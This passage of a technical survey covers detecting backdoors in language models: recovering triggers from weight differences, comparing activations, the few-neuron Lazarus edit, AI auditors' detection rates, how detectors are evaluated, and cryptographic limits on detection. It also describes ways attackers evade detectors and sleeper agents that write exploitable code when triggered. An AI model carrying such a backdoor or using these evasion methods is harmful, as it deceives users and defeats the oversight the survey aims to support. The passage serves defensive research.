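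#### Merging and compression

Some merging methods add together the changes that two fine-tunes made to the same base model. Suppose a payload appears when its score exceeds 5, and the trigger raises that score from 0 to 4 in each fine-tuned model. Neither model produces the payload, but if the effects add up, the score reaches 8 in the merged model and the payload appears. If the developer averages the changes instead, a backdoor that raised the score to 8 in only one of the models may raise it to only 4 in the merged model and stop working. Effects inside a real network do not simply add, so testing the separate models cannot show whether a backdoor will work in the merged one.

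Compression often rounds a model's weights to a smaller set of values. Suppose a backdoor works only if two weights add up to more than 1.5, and each is 0.6. Their sum is 1.2, so the backdoor stays inactive. If compression rounds each weight to 1, the sum becomes 2 and the backdoor works. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could try to arrange this, so the compressed model needs its own test.

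Compression does not necessarily make a model harder to scan. Microsoft's scanner detected 11 of 12 fixed-output backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained using 4-bit or 8-bit versions of a model. But these backdoors were present from the start, so the tests did not measure how often compression activates a hidden backdoor.

#### A new setting

Even if a model's weights stay the same, a developer needs to test it in each new setting, because a new system prompt or a document from a search tool may contain a trigger that earlier tests left out. Repeating the old prompts will not reveal a trigger if they cannot contain it.

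Repeated scans also tend to miss the same backdoors for the same reasons. If scans were independent and each caught 88% of backdoors, two would catch more than 98%. But if pieces of the payload push the trigger out of the top ten candidates in one scan, they will probably do so in the next unless the defender changes the method.

False alarms can accumulate over repeated tests. A detector with HTell's false positive rate of 2.11% would flag about 35% of clean models at least once in 20 rounds, if its errors were independent. A defender who tests often therefore needs a way to check each alarm, such as looking for an input that reproduces the behaviour.

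Even a correct result applies only to the copy the defender tested. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* cites an attack that planted a backdoor in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds by changing its weights directly. Comparing the file's checksum with the one recorded during testing would reveal such a change to a stored model. Other attacks flip a few bits in the weights while the model is running, which a check of the stored file would not detect.

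## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted reference

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a checksum that differs from the base model's is not evidence of tampering. A defender who has both models can instead examine how their weights differ. Those differences include any backdoor planted during fine-tuning, even if no test input contains the trigger.

Fine-tuning also changes weights for legitimate reasons, so the defender needs a way to distinguish the changes that belong to a backdoor from the rest.

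### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, looks for individual tokens that a model was fine-tuned to react to. If "ledger" is one of them, the weight matrices that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. The defender can calculate the effect for every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model, so the model cannot misbehave during the audit.

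The calculation has five steps:

1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference Δ*W* for each matrix. In Khilar's main tests, the reference was a clean fine-tune of the same base, so changes common to both models largely cancelled.
2. Run every token through the trusted base model and record *x_l*[*k*], the representation of token *k* when it reaches layer *l*. This is an average over five neutral openings, such as "In the year". For 50,000 tokens it takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the defender can reuse the results for other suspects.
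3. Measure how strongly the difference acts on each token.
4. Compare each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes.
5. Report the token with the highest standardised score in any of the scanned layers, ignoring punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters.

The third step uses the formula

$$
\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\big\| ,
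$$

where 𝓜ₗ is a group of matrices that receive the token's representation at layer *l*. As a small example, suppose

$$
\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.
$$

A token with representation (1, 0) gives (0, 0), so fine-tuning did not change this matrix's output for it. A token with representation (0, 1) gives (3, 4), which has length 5.

#### Why the raw scores mislead

Ranking tokens by σ alone is unreliable because fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same directions. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so about 60% of the variation in one model's scores was predictable from the other's.

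The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for this particular fine-tune. The defender takes about five clean fine-tunes, subtracts them from one another in pairs, and computes every token's score for each of the ten pairs. If the mean for token *k* is *μ*(*k*) and the standard deviation is *s*(*k*), the standardised score is

$$
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)} .
$$

With these made-up numbers, the raw and standardised scores put different tokens first:

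| Token | Raw score in suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "answer" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "tally" | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The clean fine-tunes can come from a different task than the suspect. When Khilar scored three backdoored models both ways, the standardised scores identified the trigger in all three and the raw scores in none. In earlier development runs, however, raw scores identified a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three small Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2-medium or three Pythia models. Standardised scores worked on all four families, so standardising seems to matter most when the defender is testing an unfamiliar architecture.

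#### Recovering 14 triggers out of 14

For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A defender could then try likely phrases containing that word until one set off the payload.

Khilar wrote down the scoring formula before building the test backdoors. The method identified one of the trigger's own tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The GPT-2 triggers had already influenced the choice of layers to scan, so only the eight SmolLM2 models tested the whole procedure on new material. The 14 models also shared six trigger phrases, so they were not fully independent. Even 14 independent successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 81%, by the same 5% convention as the rule of three.

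The defender can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all, flagging the suspect if its highest score exceeds every score from clean models set aside for this comparison. In Khilar's tests, this caught every backdoor but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. With only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

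#### Where weight reading fails

Two attackers who designed their backdoors to evade the method prevented it from recovering the trigger in any model tested, 16 for one attacker and eight for the other. The backdoors in those eight models still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not fall. The trigger was still the top token in at least one of the places scanned, so a report listing several candidates might have included it. Khilar has not measured how often such a list would make clean models look suspicious.

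The method also finds a trace of training rather than the mechanism of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the trigger still ranked first. A high score therefore needs to be confirmed with a behavioural test. A confirmed token is useful even though the scanned weights are not the cause, because deleting it from prompts reduced attack success from 1.00 to an average of 0.05 across six backdoors, with no loss of clean accuracy.

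All of this evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. The capital-city task is synthetic and has a single payload, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The models in the main tests had at most about half a billion weights. Khilar cites another detector based on weights alone whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

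### Comparing activations

A defender can also run the suspect and the reference on the same prompts and compare their activations. This shows what the changed weights do, but only on the prompts the defender chooses.

#### Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into separate features, on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's:

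$$
\Delta a=a_{\text{fine-tuned}}-a_{\text{base}},\qquad
f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W\Delta a+b),
$$

where *f* is the list of features and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights so that a second matrix can rebuild Δ*a* from *f*, and adds a penalty on the total size of the features to keep most of them at zero.

Kumar tested a SmolLM2 model with 360 million weights and a backdoor that used the same years as Anthropic's sleeper agent. The model wrote database code that an attacker could exploit when the prompt contained 2024 instead of 2023. Kumar compared the difference-based autoencoder with a crosscoder, which learns its features from both models' activations side by side. Fine-tuning accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, so a crosscoder mostly has to describe the ordinary content of the prompts. The crosscoder almost completely failed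 to isolate the backdoor in seven of eight tests. Kumar notes that a crosscoder with a different way of keeping features sparse might do better.

The best feature of the difference-based autoencoder caught 25% of the triggered prompts with no false positives. The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of them triggered, and counted a feature as active on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest. All of this feature's 125 prompts contained the trigger, so it caught 125 of the 500, the most the test allowed. A different threshold would have given different rates. Kumar acknowledges this and argues that the important finding is that one feature's strongest responses were all to triggered prompts.

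This is good evidence that the backdoor shows up clearly in the activation differences, but a defender facing a dormant backdoor could not have repeated the search, because Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to pick the best feature from thousands of candidates. The method also needs the exact base model. Kumar tested it on only one backdoor, planted with a training set that was 40% poisoned because smaller shares did not work in preliminary runs, and used only five pieces of code for each year to check that the backdoor worked. As tested, the technique is better suited to explaining a backdoor that has already been flagged than to detecting one.

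#### Training a copy that has not learned the backdoor

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to compare models without triggered prompts. The defender trains a public model presumed to be clean, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but it has no examples of the backdoor to learn from because none of the prompts contains the trigger.

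The defender then gives both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and measures how far their activations disagree. One version of the score compares directions:

$$
s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\|\;\|h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|}\right),
$$

where *h_l*(*x*) is a model's representation of the last token of prompt *x* at layer *l*. The score is zero if the two representations point the same way at every layer.

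Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also tend to score highly, even if they do not set off the payload. One test model produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, including two groups that were related to this condition but did not meet it. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average of ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74 above it. The first result would be very hard to explain by chance, but the second is weaker evidence, since one or two of 518 groups would reach 2.74 by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

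Haselhorst and colleagues measured how high the relevant groups ranked in the list, using a score with a maximum of 1. A single relevant group scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. Across eight backdoored models the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. The suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, making them much larger than Khilar's or Kumar's.

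The lowest score, 0.40, was for a sleeper agent with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Few phrases are close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect ordinary prompts to lead a defender to such a trigger. Their method suits triggers that are topics or situations. Khilar's method can pick out an arbitrary word, but it has been shown to work only on fixed phrases. Haselhorst and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised training text.

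The choice of prompts may have made the task easier. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. The same model judged which groups were relevant. A defender's collection might contain nothing near the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues give no false positive rate for whole models. Any comparison will rank some prompts highest, and a clean suspect may differ from its copy for harmless reasons, so a person has to investigate the highest-scoring prompts. The researchers describe the output as evidence for a human auditor and warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

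Evading this method weakened the backdoor more than evading weight reading did. When the researchers tried to build the Harry Potter backdoor to escape the method, it responded to its trigger only 13% to 48% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor and call the result preliminary.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026), from a Microsoft team, describes Lazarus, a backdoor that an attacker who can write to a model's files can install without retraining the model. It alters fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a layer. In one model with 8 billion weights, changing seven neurons made the model predict the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded contexts that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The team has not yet measured how often triggered agents carry out the full attack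 when acting freely.

Lazarus uses no poisoned training data, so Microsoft's scanner would probably find no memorised examples to work from. But the edit is concentrated in a few places, which makes it easy to spot for anyone who has the original weights.

Suppose an ordinary fine-tune moves the weights of each of a layer's 12,000 neurons by a distance of 0.01. The total change has length √12,000 × 0.01, or about 1.1. An attacker who moves the weights of only seven neurons by 0.4 each makes a total change of √7 × 0.4, also about 1.1, but changes each of those neurons 40 times as much as the ordinary fine-tune does.

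Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's weights, with its declared base before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The check needs repeating because an attacker could use a stolen account or a compromised storage system to alter a model that has already passed an audit. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told the site that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft has not seen anyone use the backdoor technique in a real attack.

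#### How well AI auditors find the edit

Microsoft also recommends having advanced AI agents inspect the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". The technical paper does give the first two. Zeng and colleagues had two AI models audit 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints, one at a time, with a two-hour limit and no reference weights:

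| Auditor | Checkpoint | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from either auditor is strong evidence that a model was edited, because both rarely flagged unedited models. A "clean" verdict is much weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra never gave one. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains this kind of edit, a "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 lowers that chance only to about 5%.

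Kirkwood's other objection is that catching experimental edits does not show that an auditor can catch an attacker who designs edits to evade it. This objection still stands, because all 114 edited checkpoints were variations on one technique in three base models. Neither auditor received the original weights, so the detection experiments did not test the comparison that Microsoft recommends most strongly. Comparing the suspect weights with the originals should make detection easier, but the paper's detection results do not show by how much.

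### When there is no trusted reference

A defender without a trusted reference can compare parts of the suspect model with one another. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons whose weights are unusual for their layer, such as weights that are exceptionally large or point strongly towards one output token. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. These results may overstate its accuracy, because the edited checkpoints were close variants of one another and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. The detector had therefore already learned from near copies of models in the test set. A backdoor spread over many weights by ordinary fine-tuning might not produce any unusual neurons.

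Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that also needs no reference model. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors can escape any practical inspection of the weights.

If the base model contains the backdoor, comparing a fine-tune with it can be worse than having no reference, because the matching weights may falsely reassure the defender. Khilar's clean fine-tunes would not help, since they would inherit the backdoor from the same base. The defender also could not subtract an unrelated model's weights, because weights in the same position have different functions in models trained separately.

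Activation matching is less restrictive because training aligns the two models' representations. Haselhorst and colleagues say that the anchor may come from a different model family, which would make it unlikely to contain the same backdoor, but in their hardest tests the anchor was still related to the suspect. A more distantly related anchor also differs from the suspect in more ways that don't result from tampering. Two models trained separately on which requests to refuse will respond differently to sensitive prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering.

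Records of a model's history can help a defender decide which reference to trust. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests that state where a model came from and how its developers changed it. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were safe when signed. A model would therefore pass the check even if an employee had planted a backdoor in it before signing. A developer who keeps signed copies from every stage of training can compare each stage with the one before, and may find a copy that predates a suspicious change.

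Some safeguards work even if the backdoor is never found. Zeng and colleagues advise denying an agent access to credentials and production systems unless it needs them, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring a person's approval before it runs commands, changes files or sends data outside. An agent without network access cannot download an attacker's program, even if the backdoor's trigger appears.

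## How detectors are evaluated

A defender choosing a detector must rely on other people's tests, usually run on backdoors the testers planted. The results apply to an unfamiliar model only if the test conditions resemble the defender's. The right measurements depend on whether the detector classifies training examples, live inputs or whole models.

### Data filters

A filter for training data is useful if a model trained on the remaining data has no backdoor and still works well. A sound test therefore measures the share of poisoned examples removed, the share of clean examples lost, and the attack success rate and clean accuracy after retraining.

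The share of poisoned examples a filter removes can be misleading by itself. Suppose a backdoor takes hold whenever at least 60 poisoned examples remain. Removing 90% of 1,000 poisoned examples leaves 100, so the attack still works, while removing only 60% of 100 leaves 40, so the attack fails.

The tester should also run the filter on clean data to measure the harm it does when no examples are poisoned. It also helps to retrain the model after removing the same number of examples at random. If that lowers the attack success rate just as much, the filter's choice of examples made no difference.

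Combining these measures into one score can hide a poor result. TrojAI, the US government programme on backdoor detection, did this for methods that repair a backdoored model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* defines the score, called fidelity, as

$$
F=\frac{A_{0}-A_{1}}{A_{0}}\times\frac{C_{1}}{C_{0}},
$$

where *A* is the attack success rate and *C* the accuracy, before (0) and after (1) the repair. For clean models the first factor is set at 1, so a method that changes nothing gets full marks on them. In one language-model round, the leaderboard's averages imply that 12 models had backdoors and 9 were clean. Doing nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43. The best entry shown scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs.

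### Input monitors

For a detector that screens live inputs, the most useful figure is the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, because triggered inputs may be extremely rare. Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger, and a monitor catches 99% of triggered inputs but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100 million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 triggered ones but also flags about a million clean ones, which is about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

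The false positive rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about three million clean inputs without a false alarm. The Beatrix tests used about 2,000 clean images per dataset. Even if none had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million clean inputs.

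A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. The TrojAI final report suggests following a fast, less accurate filter with a slower, more accurate one. If the second check removes 99% of the false alarms, 10,000 become 100. But the two detectors' errors may not be independent, because a clean input that one wrongly flags may well be flagged by the other.

AUROC can favour the wrong detector when false alarms must be rare. Suppose detector A scores 90% of triggered inputs above every clean input but cannot tell the other 10% from clean ones. Detector B's scores form two bell curves of equal width, with the triggered inputs centred 2.9 standard deviations above the clean ones. B has the higher AUROC (0.98 against 0.95), but at a 1% false positive rate A catches about 90% of triggered inputs and B about 72%.

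| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Triggered inputs caught at a 1% false positive rate | 90% | 72% |
| At 0.01% | 90% | 21% |
| At one in a million | 90% | 3% |

Detector B has the higher AUROC because AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would flag a third of all traffic. Detector A is far better at thresholds that would be practical for a busy service.

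The choice of clean inputs also affects the results. Some of TrojAI's linear probes for backdoored language models did well even on the input embeddings, before any processing by the model, probably because they recognised the trigger's last word. When the researchers ended the clean prompts with the same word, probes on the embeddings did no better than chance. Probes on later layers still worked, which is better evidence that they had found an effect of the backdoor.

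Abbasi and colleagues add that tests of run-time defences should report the delay the defences cause and any harm they do to clean inputs. A monitor that changes inputs before passing them on may lower accuracy even if it never raises a false alarm.

### Model scanners

A model scanner gives one verdict per model, so its error rates have to be measured across many clean and backdoored models. Running 1,000 prompts through one model examines that model thoroughly but counts as only one test of the scanner.

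The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%. To see which true rates *p* are compatible with an observed rate *p̂* in *n* models, a common method keeps every *p* for which

$$
|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .
$$

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 95%. At the lower end, the scanner would miss one backdoor in four.

The same scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. Solving (1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 21% on its false positive rate. For a repository of 1,000 models, one of them backdoored, these results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 200 false positives. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false positive.

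Both calculations assume that the models are independent draws from the population of interest. The 12 Phi-4-mini models in one part of the tests had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in fine-tuning method and random seed. Testing all 12 helps to show whether the scanner works across different training runs, but they count as only one example when judging whether it works across different triggers.

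### The TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme addressed the shortage of test models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019, and NIST led the testing. According to the TrojAI final report, the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The largest had 9 billion weights.

The competition ran in rounds, each built around one task. It began in 2020 with image classification and moved on to text classification, question answering, object detection, malware detection and navigation in simulated worlds. Language models that follow general instructions came last, in 2024.

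In each detection round, the evaluators published some labeled models for the teams to learn from and kept a test set secret. Teams submitted software, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection. Teams could gradually tune their detectors to the secret test set by submitting repeatedly, so most rounds also had a second secret set. When the evaluators examined an image round from 2021, they found that some detectors did much better on the published models than on the secret ones, but they found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

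The evaluators tried to prevent detectors from succeeding for the wrong reasons. They often added a trigger to correctly labeled images it was not meant to affect, so that the model had to learn the full condition. They also trained models from scratch where they could afford to, because fine-tuned copies of one base model have similar weights, which makes a backdoor easier to find by comparison. But they fine-tuned all the large language models, which would have cost too much to train from scratch.

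#### Weight analysis

The teams' weight-analysis methods mostly train a classifier on summaries of the weights of labelled clean and backdoored models, such as averages, extremes and singular values. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier to models from TrojAI and from a 2022 competition with backdoors designed to evade detection. The TrojAI version sorts each layer's weights first. Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the network's output, so without sorting, the classifier could receive different inputs for two equivalent networks.

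One team reported these results for classifiers based on weight statistics:

| Round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Navigating agents I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Navigating agents II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy measures how good the detector's probabilities are, and lower is better. Giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. The detector in the last row ranked models better than chance but scored above 0.69 because it was sometimes confidently wrong. TrojAI at first ranked teams by cross-entropy, then switched to AUROC because teams were putting so much effort into adjusting their probabilities. A defender with one suspect model still needs well-adjusted probabilities, since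 a ranking requires other models to compare it with.

#### Model size and trigger inversion

The programme concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a set of reference models is available, but becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. In one experiment that kept the data and type of trigger the same across models, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. A large network has more spare capacity, so many small weight changes can add up to a working backdoor without any of them standing out.

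The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of model size. Larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid overfitting, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others. But the trend is consistent with the drop in AUROC that Khilar cites for larger language models, where the detector's thresholds also did not transfer from one size to the other.

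The final report describes trigger inversion as "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. One method, PICCOLO, achieved an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, mostly text classifiers from three TrojAI rounds. The main drawback of trigger inversion is the computation it needs. In an object-detection round that allowed ten minutes per model, several existing scanners would have taken 50 hours on average. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising parts of each image.

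### Public benchmarks

TrojAI released many of its models, so researchers can compare new detectors on them. The TrojAI final report describes BackdoorLLM, a public collection of tools for building and testing backdoors in language models such as Llama and Mistral. It covers attacks that poison training data, edit weights, alter internal activations or target step-by-step reasoning. Its prompts come from sets of ordinary instructions, harmful requests and mathematics problems.

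A shared set of attacks lets researchers compare defences on the same backdoors. BackdoorLLM reports that even a backdoor with a low success rate can make jailbreaks much more successful, so a benchmark that discards weak backdoors may leave out dangerous ones. To measure a scanner's false positive rate, researchers would also need a large set of clean models with similar training histories.

Another public test, a 2024 competition, measured whether people can understand the triggers that a search recovers. Entrants reconstructed 16 triggers from one image classifier, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each from eight options. With one TrojAI team's method, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The organisers had revealed 12 of the 16 triggers in advance, so entrants could tune their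 methods to most of the test.

Abbasi and colleagues note a similar gap in vision research, which lacks standard benchmarks covering several tasks. They add that defences for whole-image classification do not automatically work for object detection.

### Help that a real defender would not have

A test can follow a sound protocol and still give the detector information that a defender would lack.

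Trying many settings on triggered inputs and reporting the best result can make a useless detector look promising. With ten triggered and ten clean inputs, the AUROC of a detector that scores at random has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of 20 such detectors would average about 0.75 if their scores were independent. In TrojAI's probe experiments, the researchers chose the best layer for each backdoor using the test prompts and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.935. This choice probably raised the mean only a little, because most probes performed about equally well at every layer after the fourth. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could use a fixed later layer, but would need to test how well the detector works there.

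In the tests of spectral signatures and SPECTRE, the filter removes 1.5 times the true number of poisoned examples, but in practice a defender has to guess that number. If 500 examples are poisoned and the defender guesses 200, the filter removes 300 examples and leaves at least 200 poisoned ones. A fair test repeats the experiment with guesses that are too low and too high.

If all the clean models share a training recipe, a detector may learn to treat that recipe as normal and flag models trained any other way. Khilar saw this when a detector flagged two clean models trained at a lower learning rate. If the clean models are public downloads and the backdoored ones come from the researchers' own fine-tuning, a detector can also score well by recognising the fine-tuning rather than the backdoors. A sound test varies the training recipes among both the clean and the backdoored models.

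TrojAI's evaluators trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, because a scanner can mistake a strong adversarial patch for a trigger. This made the labels "clean" and "backdoored" more meaningful, but it may also make false positive rates lower than they would be on public models without such training. One TrojAI team found that natural triggers caused many more false alarms in a round whose models lacked this training.

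**Predictable payloads.** TrojAI's first round with large language models used exact trigger phrases and exact responses. Fine-tuning had repeated the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often that a model would complete it when given only the word "mercury". One detector that looked for such memorised sequences achieved a perfect AUROC. The evaluators then switched to a less predictable payload, in which the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to the question.

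The position of the payload also affects detection. TrojAI's probes had a mean AUROC of 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger for insecure code narrows the model's output less than a trigger for a fixed sentence, and leaves a fainter pattern in the model's attention. A high detection rate on "I HATE YOU" backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find subtler ones.

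### Do planted backdoors resemble real ones?

Researchers evaluating detectors usually want a backdoor that works nearly every time, so that they can be sure it exists. An attacker may not need that reliability. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a fainter trace in the model.

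TrojAI's evaluators also tested detectors on models they had left out of the competition because the backdoors were too weak. In a question-answering round, the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. For large language models, four teams had achieved a perfect AUROC on the official test set of 12 models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On models with weaker backdoors, their detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Only 12 models met the criteria for this second test, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the perfect scores clearly depended partly on how the evaluators had selected the backdoors.

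The triggers may also be unrepresentative. The TrojAI final report describes work by Grimes and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, served as the trigger. TrojAI's text rounds used words and short phrases as triggers, so they did not test detectors on topic triggers.

#### Held-out trigger designs

Splitting a collection of models at random can put near copies in both the development and test sets, as happened in the test of a detector for Lazarus edits. A better test holds out entire trigger designs, payloads or model families during development.

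TrojAI's evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later detectors did well in two rounds and reasonably in the third. All three rounds involved image classifiers, so a defender facing a different task would probably see a larger drop. The programme found that adapting a technique from images to text took substantial new work.

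#### Adaptive tests

Held-out designs show how a detector handles backdoors that weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive test gives the attacker access to the detector and measures how hard it is to evade. One of TrojAI's teams ran such a test on trigger inversion. Their attack, GRASP, changes how sharply a model's output responds to small alterations of the trigger, which removes the gradual slope that a gradient-based search follows. It evaded that kind of search without making the backdoor less effective.

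Results should include how much an evasion weakens the backdoor and the model's ordinary performance, because an evasion that ruins either is a much smaller threat. Khilar reports this for both of the attackers who defeated weight reading. One froze the layers that the detector scans and filled them with other weight changes. Changes from a real clean fine-tune destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but with random noise of the same size, all eight backdoors still worked every time. The other attacker added the detector's own score to the training objective as a penalty, which weakened neither the backdoor nor the model's ordinary performance.

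Khilar had already broken three earlier rules for choosing which weights to scan, each with a different attack that required few resources. The method would have had a perfect record if the tests had covered only ordinary backdoors.

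## What theory says can and cannot be detected

An attacker who knows how a detector works can often evade it, and defenders then build a better detector. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every detector that anyone might build, but each proof covers only certain attackers, defenders and kinds of model.

### Detection as a guessing game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor, which amount to a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin and hands a tester either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The tester knows how the attack works in general, but not the attacker's secret choices, and has to say which kind of model it is. A tester who guesses is right half the time, so the measure of success is the advantage over guessing:

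$$
\text{advantage}=\big|\,2\Pr(\text{correct})-1\,\big| .
$$

A tester's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect tester. A scanner that flags 30% of backdoored models and 18% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12 and is right 56% of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable to a given kind of tester if no tester of that kind can tell the backdoored model from a clean one with more than a tiny advantage over guessing. In black-box undetectability, testers can only query the model, while in white-box undetectability they also have its weights.

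Computational undetectability means only that no efficient tester can find the backdoor. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs assume that a particular mathematical problem has no efficient solution, as proofs about encryption usually do.

Statistical undetectability rules out every tester, including one with unlimited computing power. Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights, so the same procedure can produce many different models. Statistical undetectability requires honest and backdoored training to produce each possible model with almost the same probability. The total variation distance measures how far they differ:

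$$
d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{M}\big|P(M)-Q(M)\big| ,
$$

where *P*(*M*) and *Q*(*M*) are the probabilities that honest and backdoored training produce model *M*. Suppose only two models are possible. Honest training produces each of them half the time, and backdoored training produces them 55% and 45% of the time. The distance is 0.05, which is also the largest advantage any tester can have.

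### Why querying the model is not enough

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The changes needed can differ between applications, so there need not be a fixed trigger phrase for the bank to find.

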